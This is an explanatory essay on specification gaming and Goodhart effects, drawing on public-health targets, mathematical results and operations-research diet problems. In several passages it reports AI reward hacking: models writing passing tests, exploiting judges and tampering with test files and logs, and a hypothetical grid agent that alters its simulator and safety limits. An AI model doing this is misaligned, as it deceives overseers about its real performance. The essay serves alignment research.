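# Is it easy or hard to specify objectives for capable optimizers? The evidence

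## What specifying an objective means, and what would count as hard

Specifying an objective means writing down what counts as success for a process that will then search for ways to achieve it. For example, a health ministry sets its clinics a waiting-time target, or a programmer gives a learning system a numerical reward. The process works from the written objective, so it can meet that objective without achieving what its author intended.

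People who build AI systems particularly want to know whether specifying objectives gets harder as optimizers become more capable. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, argued that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an odd solution that a poorer one would miss. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and predicts that correct rewards will become harder to write. Specification could also become easier, because a more capable system may understand what its user meant and so need less of it written down. Evidence can decide between these expectations only once "difficulty" and "capability" are clearly defined.

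### A target for doctors' appointments

In April 2004 the United Kingdom began paying general practices (family doctors' surgeries) for quick access. According to *Improving access for patients*, a practice was paid if it could show that patients could see a primary care professional within 24 hours and a general practitioner (GP) within 48. *Patient experience of access to primary care* (Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves, 2010) reports that many practices pursued the target by substantially cutting the number of appointments patients could book in advance. Ward, in *The patient will see you now*, described patients who wanted to come in a week later and had to call back nearer the day. When the Healthcare Commission, then the health service's inspectorate, surveyed 117,000 patients in England, 30% complained that they could not book ahead. 4ni's *report criticises gp advance appointments*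 included both that figure and an official reply that the target had brought quicker appointments, and both can be true.

An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options for one that scores highly. The practice is an optimizer because it could arrange its diary in many ways and chose one that earned the payment. Scheduling software, an evolutionary algorithm or a bidder at an auction would also be one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word for systems that run an internal search against an explicitly represented objective. The wider definition used here doesn't depend on how a system works internally.

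The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, it is roughly that people can see a doctor when they need to. The *proxy* is the written or learned score that the optimizer gets instead, here access within 48 hours. Almost every target is a proxy. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on hospital waiting times, points out that a six-hour limit in an emergency department is meant to prevent overly long waits, and that nobody wants every patient to wait six hours.

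A proxy can differ from the intended objective and still do its job. *Misspecification* is a difference that changes which options rank highest. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen, yet it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does: it puts a clean attic (1 point to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (2 points). In their formal definition a proxy is *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

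$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward that the behaviour can expect to earn. This condition is strict, since one reversed pair anywhere is enough, even between two options that no optimizer would end up choosing.

Designers arrive at such proxies in several ways. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish giving the right considerations the wrong weights, measuring a concept by the wrong quantity (average speed instead of journey time), and measuring over too narrow a scope. The appointments target had too narrow a scope, because it covered only the next two days. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds that a designer who is mistaken about what an agent can do may write a reward that would have worked for the agent they imagined.

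*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what its author intended. A student who copies a classmate's homework is doing it, and so were the practices. When an AI system does it by exploiting its reward, test or grader, it is usually called *reward hacking*. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down. An agent can do this without any wish to cheat, as long as its search finds flipping the block before stacking it.

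### Goodhart's law

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls summing this up at a conference in Sydney by saying that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. Goodhart meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation. Others turned it into a law, often using the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

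Several different mechanisms can produce the collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- *Regressional*: picking the option with the best score also picks for error in the score, a matter of plain statistics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy, such as winds beyond what a gauge can measure.
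- *Causal*: someone raises the measure without moving the thing it used to indicate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites language models that write passing tests for their code, with none of the careful development that normally makes tests a sign of correctness.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with goals of its own, responds to the measure. The GP practices belong here.

How much this matters depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly the optimizer pursues the proxy. Pressure is greater when the optimizer searches more options, trains for longer, or moves further from its starting behaviour. Heavy pressure does not always cause harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero as the proxy rises, but the expected value of the goal still rises to its maximum. In the strong case,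 the goal falls to its minimum. A broken correlation is therefore weak evidence of harm until someone has measured the goal itself.

### A wrong objective, or a wrongly learned one

Systems that learn can also fail when the objective is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end, because they had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

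*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and received repeated penalties.

Those penalties suggest checking how the written objective scores the bad behaviour. The agent behind the wrong bot scored badly on its own reward, so the reward was sound and the learning had failed. The practices that stopped advance booking scored well on the target and were paid for it, so the target was at fault. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the designer's goal and the written objective *outer alignment*. If the trained system is itself an optimizer, *inner alignment* is the match between the written objective and the one the system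 has acquired. The difficulty of writing objectives concerns only outer alignment.

The line between specification errors and goal misgeneralization is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which would make the fixed coin a specification error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both failures at once. The terms also overlap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

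### Four measures of difficulty

An objective can be hard to specify because first attempts often fail, because a repair takes a lot of work, because a failure destroys much of the intended value, or because nobody notices the failure. The Lego reward and the appointments target both failed at the first attempt, but they differ on the other measures.

| | Lego reward | Appointments target |
|---|---|---|
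| Work of repair | Two more conditions on where the blocks' faces must be | A new payment scheme with a yearly national survey |
| Intended value lost | All of it | Some of it: quick access improved, advance booking suffered |
| Noticing | Anyone watching the robot could see it | The official measure showed success |

On lost value the Lego reward is the worse failure, and on repair and noticing the appointments target is. Fitzpatrick (2005), in *The Blair backlash*, a column in a journal for GPs, recounts that practices were meeting the target by 2004, and that the prime minister seems to have learned of the side effect from a member of a television audience during the 2005 election campaign. The repair then paid practices for advance booking as well as speed, and judged both by asking patients. In 2007/08 that took 4.9 million posted questionnaires. Among respondents who had tried, 86.2%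 had got an appointment within about two days and 76.0% had managed to book further ahead, as Kontopantelis and colleagues report. Nearly a quarter still could not. (The earlier 30% came from a different survey, so the two figures do not measure the improvement.)

The measures can disagree because a failure that ruins everything tends to be obvious at once, so designers fix it before it does much damage, whereas a partial failure can continue for years. They can also disagree because undetected failures are recorded as successes, so the recorded failure rate may be lowest where failures are hardest to detect. Calculating a rate also requires a count of attempts. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, which shows that it happens in many settings but not how often.

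### Three parts of capability

*Strength of search* is the range of options that an optimizer can reach and compare. A stronger search is more likely to find a bad option that scores well, if one exists, and this is the main reason to expect objectives to become harder to specify as search gets stronger. But a stronger search can also find good options that nobody had thought of, which makes it useful when the objective is sound. Krakovna and colleagues mention the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol astonished human experts and proved pivotal.

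*Understanding of intent* is the ability to work out what people mean from what they write. It could make objectives easier to specify, because the optimizer can fill gaps in the wording or ask about them. *Expectation Alignment* proposes algorithms that use the likely causes of a designer's mistake to choose better questions. But understanding only helps if it governs what the optimizer does. For example, practice staff almost certainly knew that patients like to book ahead, but they were paid for something else.

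*Knowledge of the scoring process* covers what the grader checks, when and how. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* reports that hospitals got better at gaming the target the longer it was in place. Wang and colleagues describe a similar escalation in AI, in which models first exploit surface features such as length, then the judge's biases, and eventually the test files and logs people would use to check on them. This is fairly new. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out deliberate manipulation of the proxy because its models were not powerful enough for it, and warned that its results might not hold once models were. Knowledge of the scoring process matters most for whether failures are noticed, since an optimizer that knows where the grader looks can fail elsewhere. It could occasionally help, if the optimizer also knows that an audit would catch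 the trick.

A larger or better-trained model may well improve on all three at once. If so, comparing a weak model with a strong one shows only the net effect, and researchers need a more careful design to tell which of the three was responsible.

### An example with three options

Suppose only three options exist, and each has a score for the proxy and a score for the intended objective, both on the same scale. An option's *proxy gap* is the difference between its two scores.

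| Option | Proxy | Intended | Proxy gap | Repaired proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

A weak optimizer finds only A, which has an intended score of 5. A stronger one also finds B and selects it, raising the intended score to 7. The strongest finds all three options and selects C because of its proxy score of 10, and the intended score falls to 1. The proxy was wrong from the start because it ranked C above B, but this did no harm until an optimizer could find C. A designer who tested only the two weaker optimizers would have seen both scores rise together and concluded that the proxy was sound.

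The repair lowers C's proxy score to 4, perhaps by adding a penalty for whatever makes C bad. Now the strongest optimizer chooses B and delivers 7. The proxy still overrates B by a point, but this does no harm because it ranks the options correctly. A less thorough repair that lowered C only to 6 would also lead the strongest optimizer to choose B, but an optimizer that found A and C but missed B would still choose C.

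Suppose the designer then uses still stronger optimizers and requires an intended score of at least 7. Difficulty grows if each optimizer finds more options like C, so that the next needs two more repairs and the one after it needs five. Difficulty stays flat if each stronger optimizer needs about one more repair. It shrinks if stronger optimizers need fewer repairs, or none. One of them might find an option D that scores 12 on the original proxy and 9 on the intended objective, which would beat C without any repair. Another might recognise that nobody wanted C and choose B. These patterns describe only the number of repairs, and the other measures could change differently. For example, each step might still need one repair while each new fault took longer to find.

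The intended score alone is not always enough to tell which pattern holds, because results can improve with capability even as the loss from a badly written objective grows. Suppose an optimizer delivers 6 when the best option within its reach was worth 9. Its user does better than the weak optimizer's user did with A, but loses 3 points to misspecification, which took nothing from the weak optimizer's result.

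## What mathematical results predict as optimization gets stronger

Whether a stronger optimizer loses more to a badly written objective depends on what is wrong with the objective. In Wang and colleagues' "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", a reward reduces complicated human values to a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Training then pushes a model towards whichever is easier to produce, and they expect this to do more damage as models become more capable. This is a hypothesis about real systems, whereas theorems start from explicit assumptions, and different assumptions give different trends.

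### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a designer scores several options, and each score equals the option's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The optimizer picks the option with the highest score. That score is more likely than the others to contain a large positive error, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its score. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

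Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the truly best one, and write $v$ for a true value and $\tilde v$ for a score. Then

$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $c$, and the second because $c$ scored at least as high as $b$. The right-hand side averages zero because $b$'s score is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The proof works for error distributions of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent.

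The disappointment grows with the number of options. If three options have the same true value and their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart and 0.07 for a spacing of three. (The 2006 paper had printed 0.22 and 0.00.) The disappointment also shrinks when options share errors. For example, the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all depend on one guess about how much oil is there. A mistake in that guess raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has less effect on which option wins.

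A stronger search can help only if the options differ in true value. Let the true value $V$ and the error $X$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the proxy be $U = V + X$. Because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so an option that scores $u$ has an average true value of $u/2$. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of ten scores averages about 2.2, and the option with that score has an average true value of about 1.1. The same calculation works for larger searches.

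| Options searched | Proxy score of the choice | True value of the choice | Proxy gap | True value of the best option | Loss from using the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

The proxy gap and the true value both grow, so the strongest optimizer produces the best result, even though that result's score is also the most exaggerated. The loss in the last column grows too, but it only roughly triples while the search becomes 100,000 times larger.

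Smith and Winkler proposed combining each score with a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but keeps the scores in the same order, so the choice doesn't change. This remedy changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because it then lowers the noisier ones more. Ben-Haim objects that it also requires probabilities the designer may have no way of knowing.

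### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that errors of this kind can remove the benefit of search altogether. They assume that $X$ and $V$ are independent, that $X$ is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the required score $t$ rises,

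$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}[V].$$

An option selected for an extreme score is, on average, no better than one picked at random. When a sum involving a heavy-tailed quantity is very large, it is usually because one term is extreme, and here that term can only be the error.

For example, let $V$ be standard normal as before, but let the chance that an error exceeds $x$ be $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 30 and the largest of a million about 1,000, whereas true values hardly ever exceed 5. The option that looks best is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Its true value averages about 0.08 when there are 1,000 options and about 0.003 when there are a million. With normal errors, the averages were 2.29 and 3.44.

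The effect of stronger optimization depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the true value. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a finite mean, half of any score would still be true value on average. An investor searching for a rare, enormous success may be in this position.

Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *reward model* learns to predict which outputs people prefer and then serves as the proxy. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. It behaves like the starting model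 nearly all the time but, with a small probability $c/t$, produces an output whose reward exceeds $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward however large $t$ is, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The average true value hardly changes. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and training might well find a different one.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value give the opposite result. If the true value has no upper limit, its expected level rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. In a separate search for inputs with extremely high rewards, the researchers found none high enough to matter, though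 they covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of the true value, and they probably aren't. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true performance fell under strong optimization against small reward models, which independent light-tailed errors would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this, and they show how it could with an example in which scores are exact for very good and very bad options, but have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for options truly worth between −1 and 1. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to mediocre options with large errors. Selecting for extreme scores therefore cannot raise the expected true value above 1, even though every score is unbiased and no error is heavy-tailed.

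### Attributes left out of the objective

A designer may also leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that the user values and that all draw on limited resources. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure.

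Suppose the system begins with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. Optimization could then go through these stages:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because revenue and engagement start so low that improving them is worth the loss in the other two attributes. It falls once the system has taken too much from those two.

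The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for instance, when further gains in an attribute are worth less and less for the resources they use. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute then eventually pushes the user's utility below any given level, whatever search method the optimizer uses.

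The results in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depend on strong conditions. The optimizer must keep going until the proxy can rise no further, and what the designer left out must compete with what the optimizer is pursuing. A recommender that increased engagement by fixing slow page loads, for example, might not reduce diversity. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review recorded concern about how far the results apply to real settings.

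The result also assumes that the designer leaves the proxy unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can keep gaining if the designer revises it often enough, provided that each revision covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. Each proxy is then safe within some neighbourhood of the current state, and the designer has to replace it before the optimizer leaves that neighbourhood. If the optimizer can also hold all the omitted attributes constant between revisions, the process converges on the best possible state. Holding them constant is hard, because the designer would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. A faster optimizer leaves each neighbourhood sooner, so the designer must revise the proxy more often as capability increases, even if each revision is no harder than the last.

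### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Some proxies might be safe without revision. A proxy is *unhackable* if it never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one. The proxy that rewarded the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning just the attic every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher.

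Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the optimizer can choose from all randomized behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is simplest for an optimizer that can choose randomly between the best plan and the worst at the start, with any probabilities. Any other behaviour $\pi$ matches one of these mixtures on the proxy and one on the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one measure and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they never differ for any $\pi$, the two measures rank all behaviours the same way. The problem remains even if we consider only behaviours that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But if the optimizer has only a finite list of behaviours, there is always an unhackable proxy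 that is not constant and does not rank them exactly as the true reward does.

This makes perfect safety very demanding, but it does not predict a trend as optimization gets stronger. The theorem concerns which behaviours exist, and it applies equally to weak and strong optimizers. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and the robot example shows why. A perfect optimizer of the robot's proxy would clean the attic and the bedroom every day, leaving at most the kitchen uncleaned.

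### Rewarding a means to an end

A small error in an objective can do great damage if the optimizer can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state example. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the start.

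Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and an attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred. An agent that keeps going round earns about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 50 for the intermediate state, as a reward for progress. On the proxy, going round earns about 10.3 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50. The agent therefore stays there, and the user gets the worst possible result, a loss of 1 at every step.

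The theorem covers only this three-state example. If the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit, even slightly mixing a state's own reward with the value of what it leads to produces the worst result. Common methods of learning rewards can cause this mixing. People who compare short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one heading somewhere good, and the learning method treats that preference as a reward for the clip itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Other ways of rewarding progress are harmless because they leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged, so the average size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to the damage they can do. An agent too weak to find the loop avoids it, and once an agent has found it, a stronger one can do no worse, so the damage does not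 grow steadily with capability here either.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader claim: almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Their model has four main premises:

- The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it in advance. (An objective that scored actions, for example by how closely they imitated a person's, would fall outside the model.)
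- The proxy contains no information about the agent's environment beyond what the designer's true preferences already reveal.
- The agent knows its environment fully and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward.
- What the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, and the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best that an agent can do with no knowledge of its environment or of the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but does little harm. The other is the best result from an agent that knows its environment fully but maximizes an objective unrelated to what anyone wants, which could be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. If the threshold is at the top of this range, the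 term can cover quite mild failures, such as an agent doing slightly worse than an ignorant one.

The main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{b} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the safety threshold and $b$ is slightly above the value of optimizing an unrelated objective, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. The quantity $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

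Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits, and if $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, much less than the text used to train a large language model, though only part of that text bears on what people want. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

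The fourth premise matters a great deal because people's preferences follow patterns, so one instruction can settle a huge number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, so $p$ becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They expect $p$ to remain tiny because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but the theorem uses the $p$ of the group that is easiest to reach. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If "the grid runs as it did last year" were one such group, and the agent could almost always achieve it, $p$ would be close to 1 and the requirement would fall to about 4 bits.

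The premise that the proxy is independent of the environment is also doubtful, because designers usually know something about where a system will work. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, a designer who knew which outcomes were attainable could name a safe one, and the factor $1/p$ would disappear. Designers also revise objectives after seeing what an optimizer does, as they did with the Lego reward and the appointments target. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a failure once someone has identified it, but argue that there are too many failures to rule out in advance. Designers who make repairs later don't need a complete list, but someone has to notice each failure while it can still be reversed. Repair may come too late in the grid example, where the agent's reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens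 the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, so the official measures look good until a blackout.

No real agent maximizes exactly. The theorem describes the end point of increasing capability and does not show how soon an optimizer would cross the threshold as it gets stronger. Marklund and colleagues add that many AI systems stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly optimize any objective after that, so it remains an open question whether they behave as if they did.

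The same paper shows that limited optimization can be useful. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best behaviours available without any knowledge, and some of these behaviours work better than others in the actual environment. Then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will beat the no-knowledge baseline. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law doesn't tell a designer how to find the right pressure, and the gain might be very small.

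### Which assumptions make the loss grow

If no score is ever wrong by more than some amount $e$, the chosen option's true value is at most $2e$ below the best option's, however many options the optimizer searches, because the chosen option scored at least as high. The loss can also stay the same or fall if the errors are normal but shrink as the search gets stronger, perhaps because a more capable system also evaluates options better. In the example with normal errors, the loss was 0.45 for a search of ten options. It would still be 0.45 for a search of a million if the standard deviation of the errors had fallen from 1 to about 0.46, and it would be lower if the errors had shrunk further.

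| Assumption | True value delivered as the optimizer strengthens | Loss compared with the best reachable option |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, independent of true value | Rises | Grows slowly |
| Independent errors with much heavier tails than true value (Kwa and colleagues) | Returns to the average | Grows |
| Errors never larger than a fixed size | Keeps within a fixed distance of the best | Stays within a fixed limit |
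| Errors that shrink fast enough as search strengthens | Rises | Flat or falling |
| Fixed proxy, omitted attributes compete for resources (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Can rise at first, then falls | Grows |
| Same, with frequent revision and omitted attributes held constant between revisions | Rises to the best possible | Falls to zero |

Growing harm is thus one of several possible outcomes, and in some settings a designer can choose which assumptions hold. For example, truthful-bidding theorems describe auction rules under which even the cleverest bidder gains nothing by lying.

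To find out which row describes a real proxy, researchers would need to measure true value separately for the options that score highest, because an ordinary sample is likely to miss rare errors. The 16,000 outputs that Kwa and colleagues scored would probably not include an error that occurs once in a million outputs, but an optimizer that searches a million would be likely to find one. Researchers would also need to check whether the errors are larger for bad options than for good ones, and whether things missing from the proxy get worse as its score rises. If people revise the proxy, researchers would need to compare how long it takes to notice and repair a fault with how long the optimizer takes to do serious damage. Comparing optimizers of different strength on the same proxy would show whether the errors shrink as search improves, if researchers measure the errors again at each level.

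## Operations research: exact solutions to incomplete models

Operations research uses mathematics to plan activities such as convoys, factory output and bus routes, and its practitioners have given written objectives to solvers since the 1940s. For linear programs, a large class of problems, a solver can find an option that provably scores at least as well on the objective as any other. If that option gives a bad result, the fault must lie in the objective, the constraints or the data rather than in the search.

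### The cheapest adequate diet

A linear program chooses quantities that make some total as small or as large as possible within stated limits. To find the cheapest adequate diet, for example, it chooses an amount $x_j$ of each food $j$ so as to

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij}x_j \ge b_i, \quad 0 \le x_j \le u_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the food's price, $a_{ij}$ is how much of nutrient $i$ it contains, $b_i$ is how much of that nutrient a person needs, and $u_j$ is an optional upper limit on the amount of the food. "Linear" means that each unit of a food adds the same cost and nutrients, no matter how many units are already in the diet.

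In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a diet chosen from 77 foods to meet nine nutritional requirements as cheaply as possible. He had no exact method for finding the cheapest combination. His diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which solves linear programs exactly. Applying it to Stigler's problem took about 120 person-days on desk calculators and lowered the cost by 24 cents a year.

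A diet like this is monotonous because the program minimizes cost and doesn't reward variety or taste. If no food has an upper limit, there is always a cheapest diet that contains no more foods than there are nutritional requirements, so adding more foods can't lower the cost.

Upper limits on servings force some variety, but whoever sets them then largely determines the menu. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* solves a small example with three foods. The solution is 1.94 servings of corn and 10 each of milk and bread, the most the program allowed of either. The solver also calculates that allowing one more serving of milk would save about 7 cents, and one more of bread about 11. A designer can use these figures to see which limits are shaping the answer, but not to find limits missing from the model.

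Dantzig later used a computer to plan a weight-loss diet for himself. By his own account, the program was meant to keep him as full as possible on a fixed number of calories, with fullness measured as the weight of the food minus its water. The first solution included an absurd quantity of vinegar, because the food tables listed vinegar as containing no water and all its weight counted as filling. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution contained about 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements had set no maximum for salt, since people rarely need one stated. When he limited the bouillon cubes, the program chose a diet heavy in bran, and when he limited the bran, it chose molasses. Dantzig and his wife, Anne, could see what was wrong each time they read the menu, and in the end she planned the diet herself.

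The story was probably embellished in retelling. As told, three repairs failed to produce an acceptable diet. Each repair took only one line but was narrow. A cap on bouillon cubes still allows other salty foods, whereas a limit on total salt would have covered them all. Teachers of the subject treat such revision as normal. AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a textbook chapter for a language for writing such programs, revises its own diet, raising the cost to $89.99, and concludes that it needs "more extensive modifications" before anyone would eat the result.

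### Objectives that people forget to list

Dantzig presumably knew that 200 bouillon cubes would be bad for him, but had not thought to write it down. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that such omissions are common. In three studies, people listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. They left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. A case study of strategic planning at a high-tech firm gave similar results.

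People may agree too readily that an objective matters once they see it, which would inflate both findings. But even if the true share were a quarter, a first draft of an objective would usually be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes therefore starts from a realistic premise, though its other conditions may not be realistic.

Some of these omissions are easy to prevent. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) attributed them to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking hard enough within that range. In three further experiments, people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them the names of categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives and a challenge without the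 warning helped less.

An absurd solution also shows which specific constraint is missing. Someone drawing up a diet wouldn't think to rule out 200 bouillon cubes, but would recognize the omission at once on seeing them in a menu. This only works if the fault is visible in the solution itself.

### Counting the right thing

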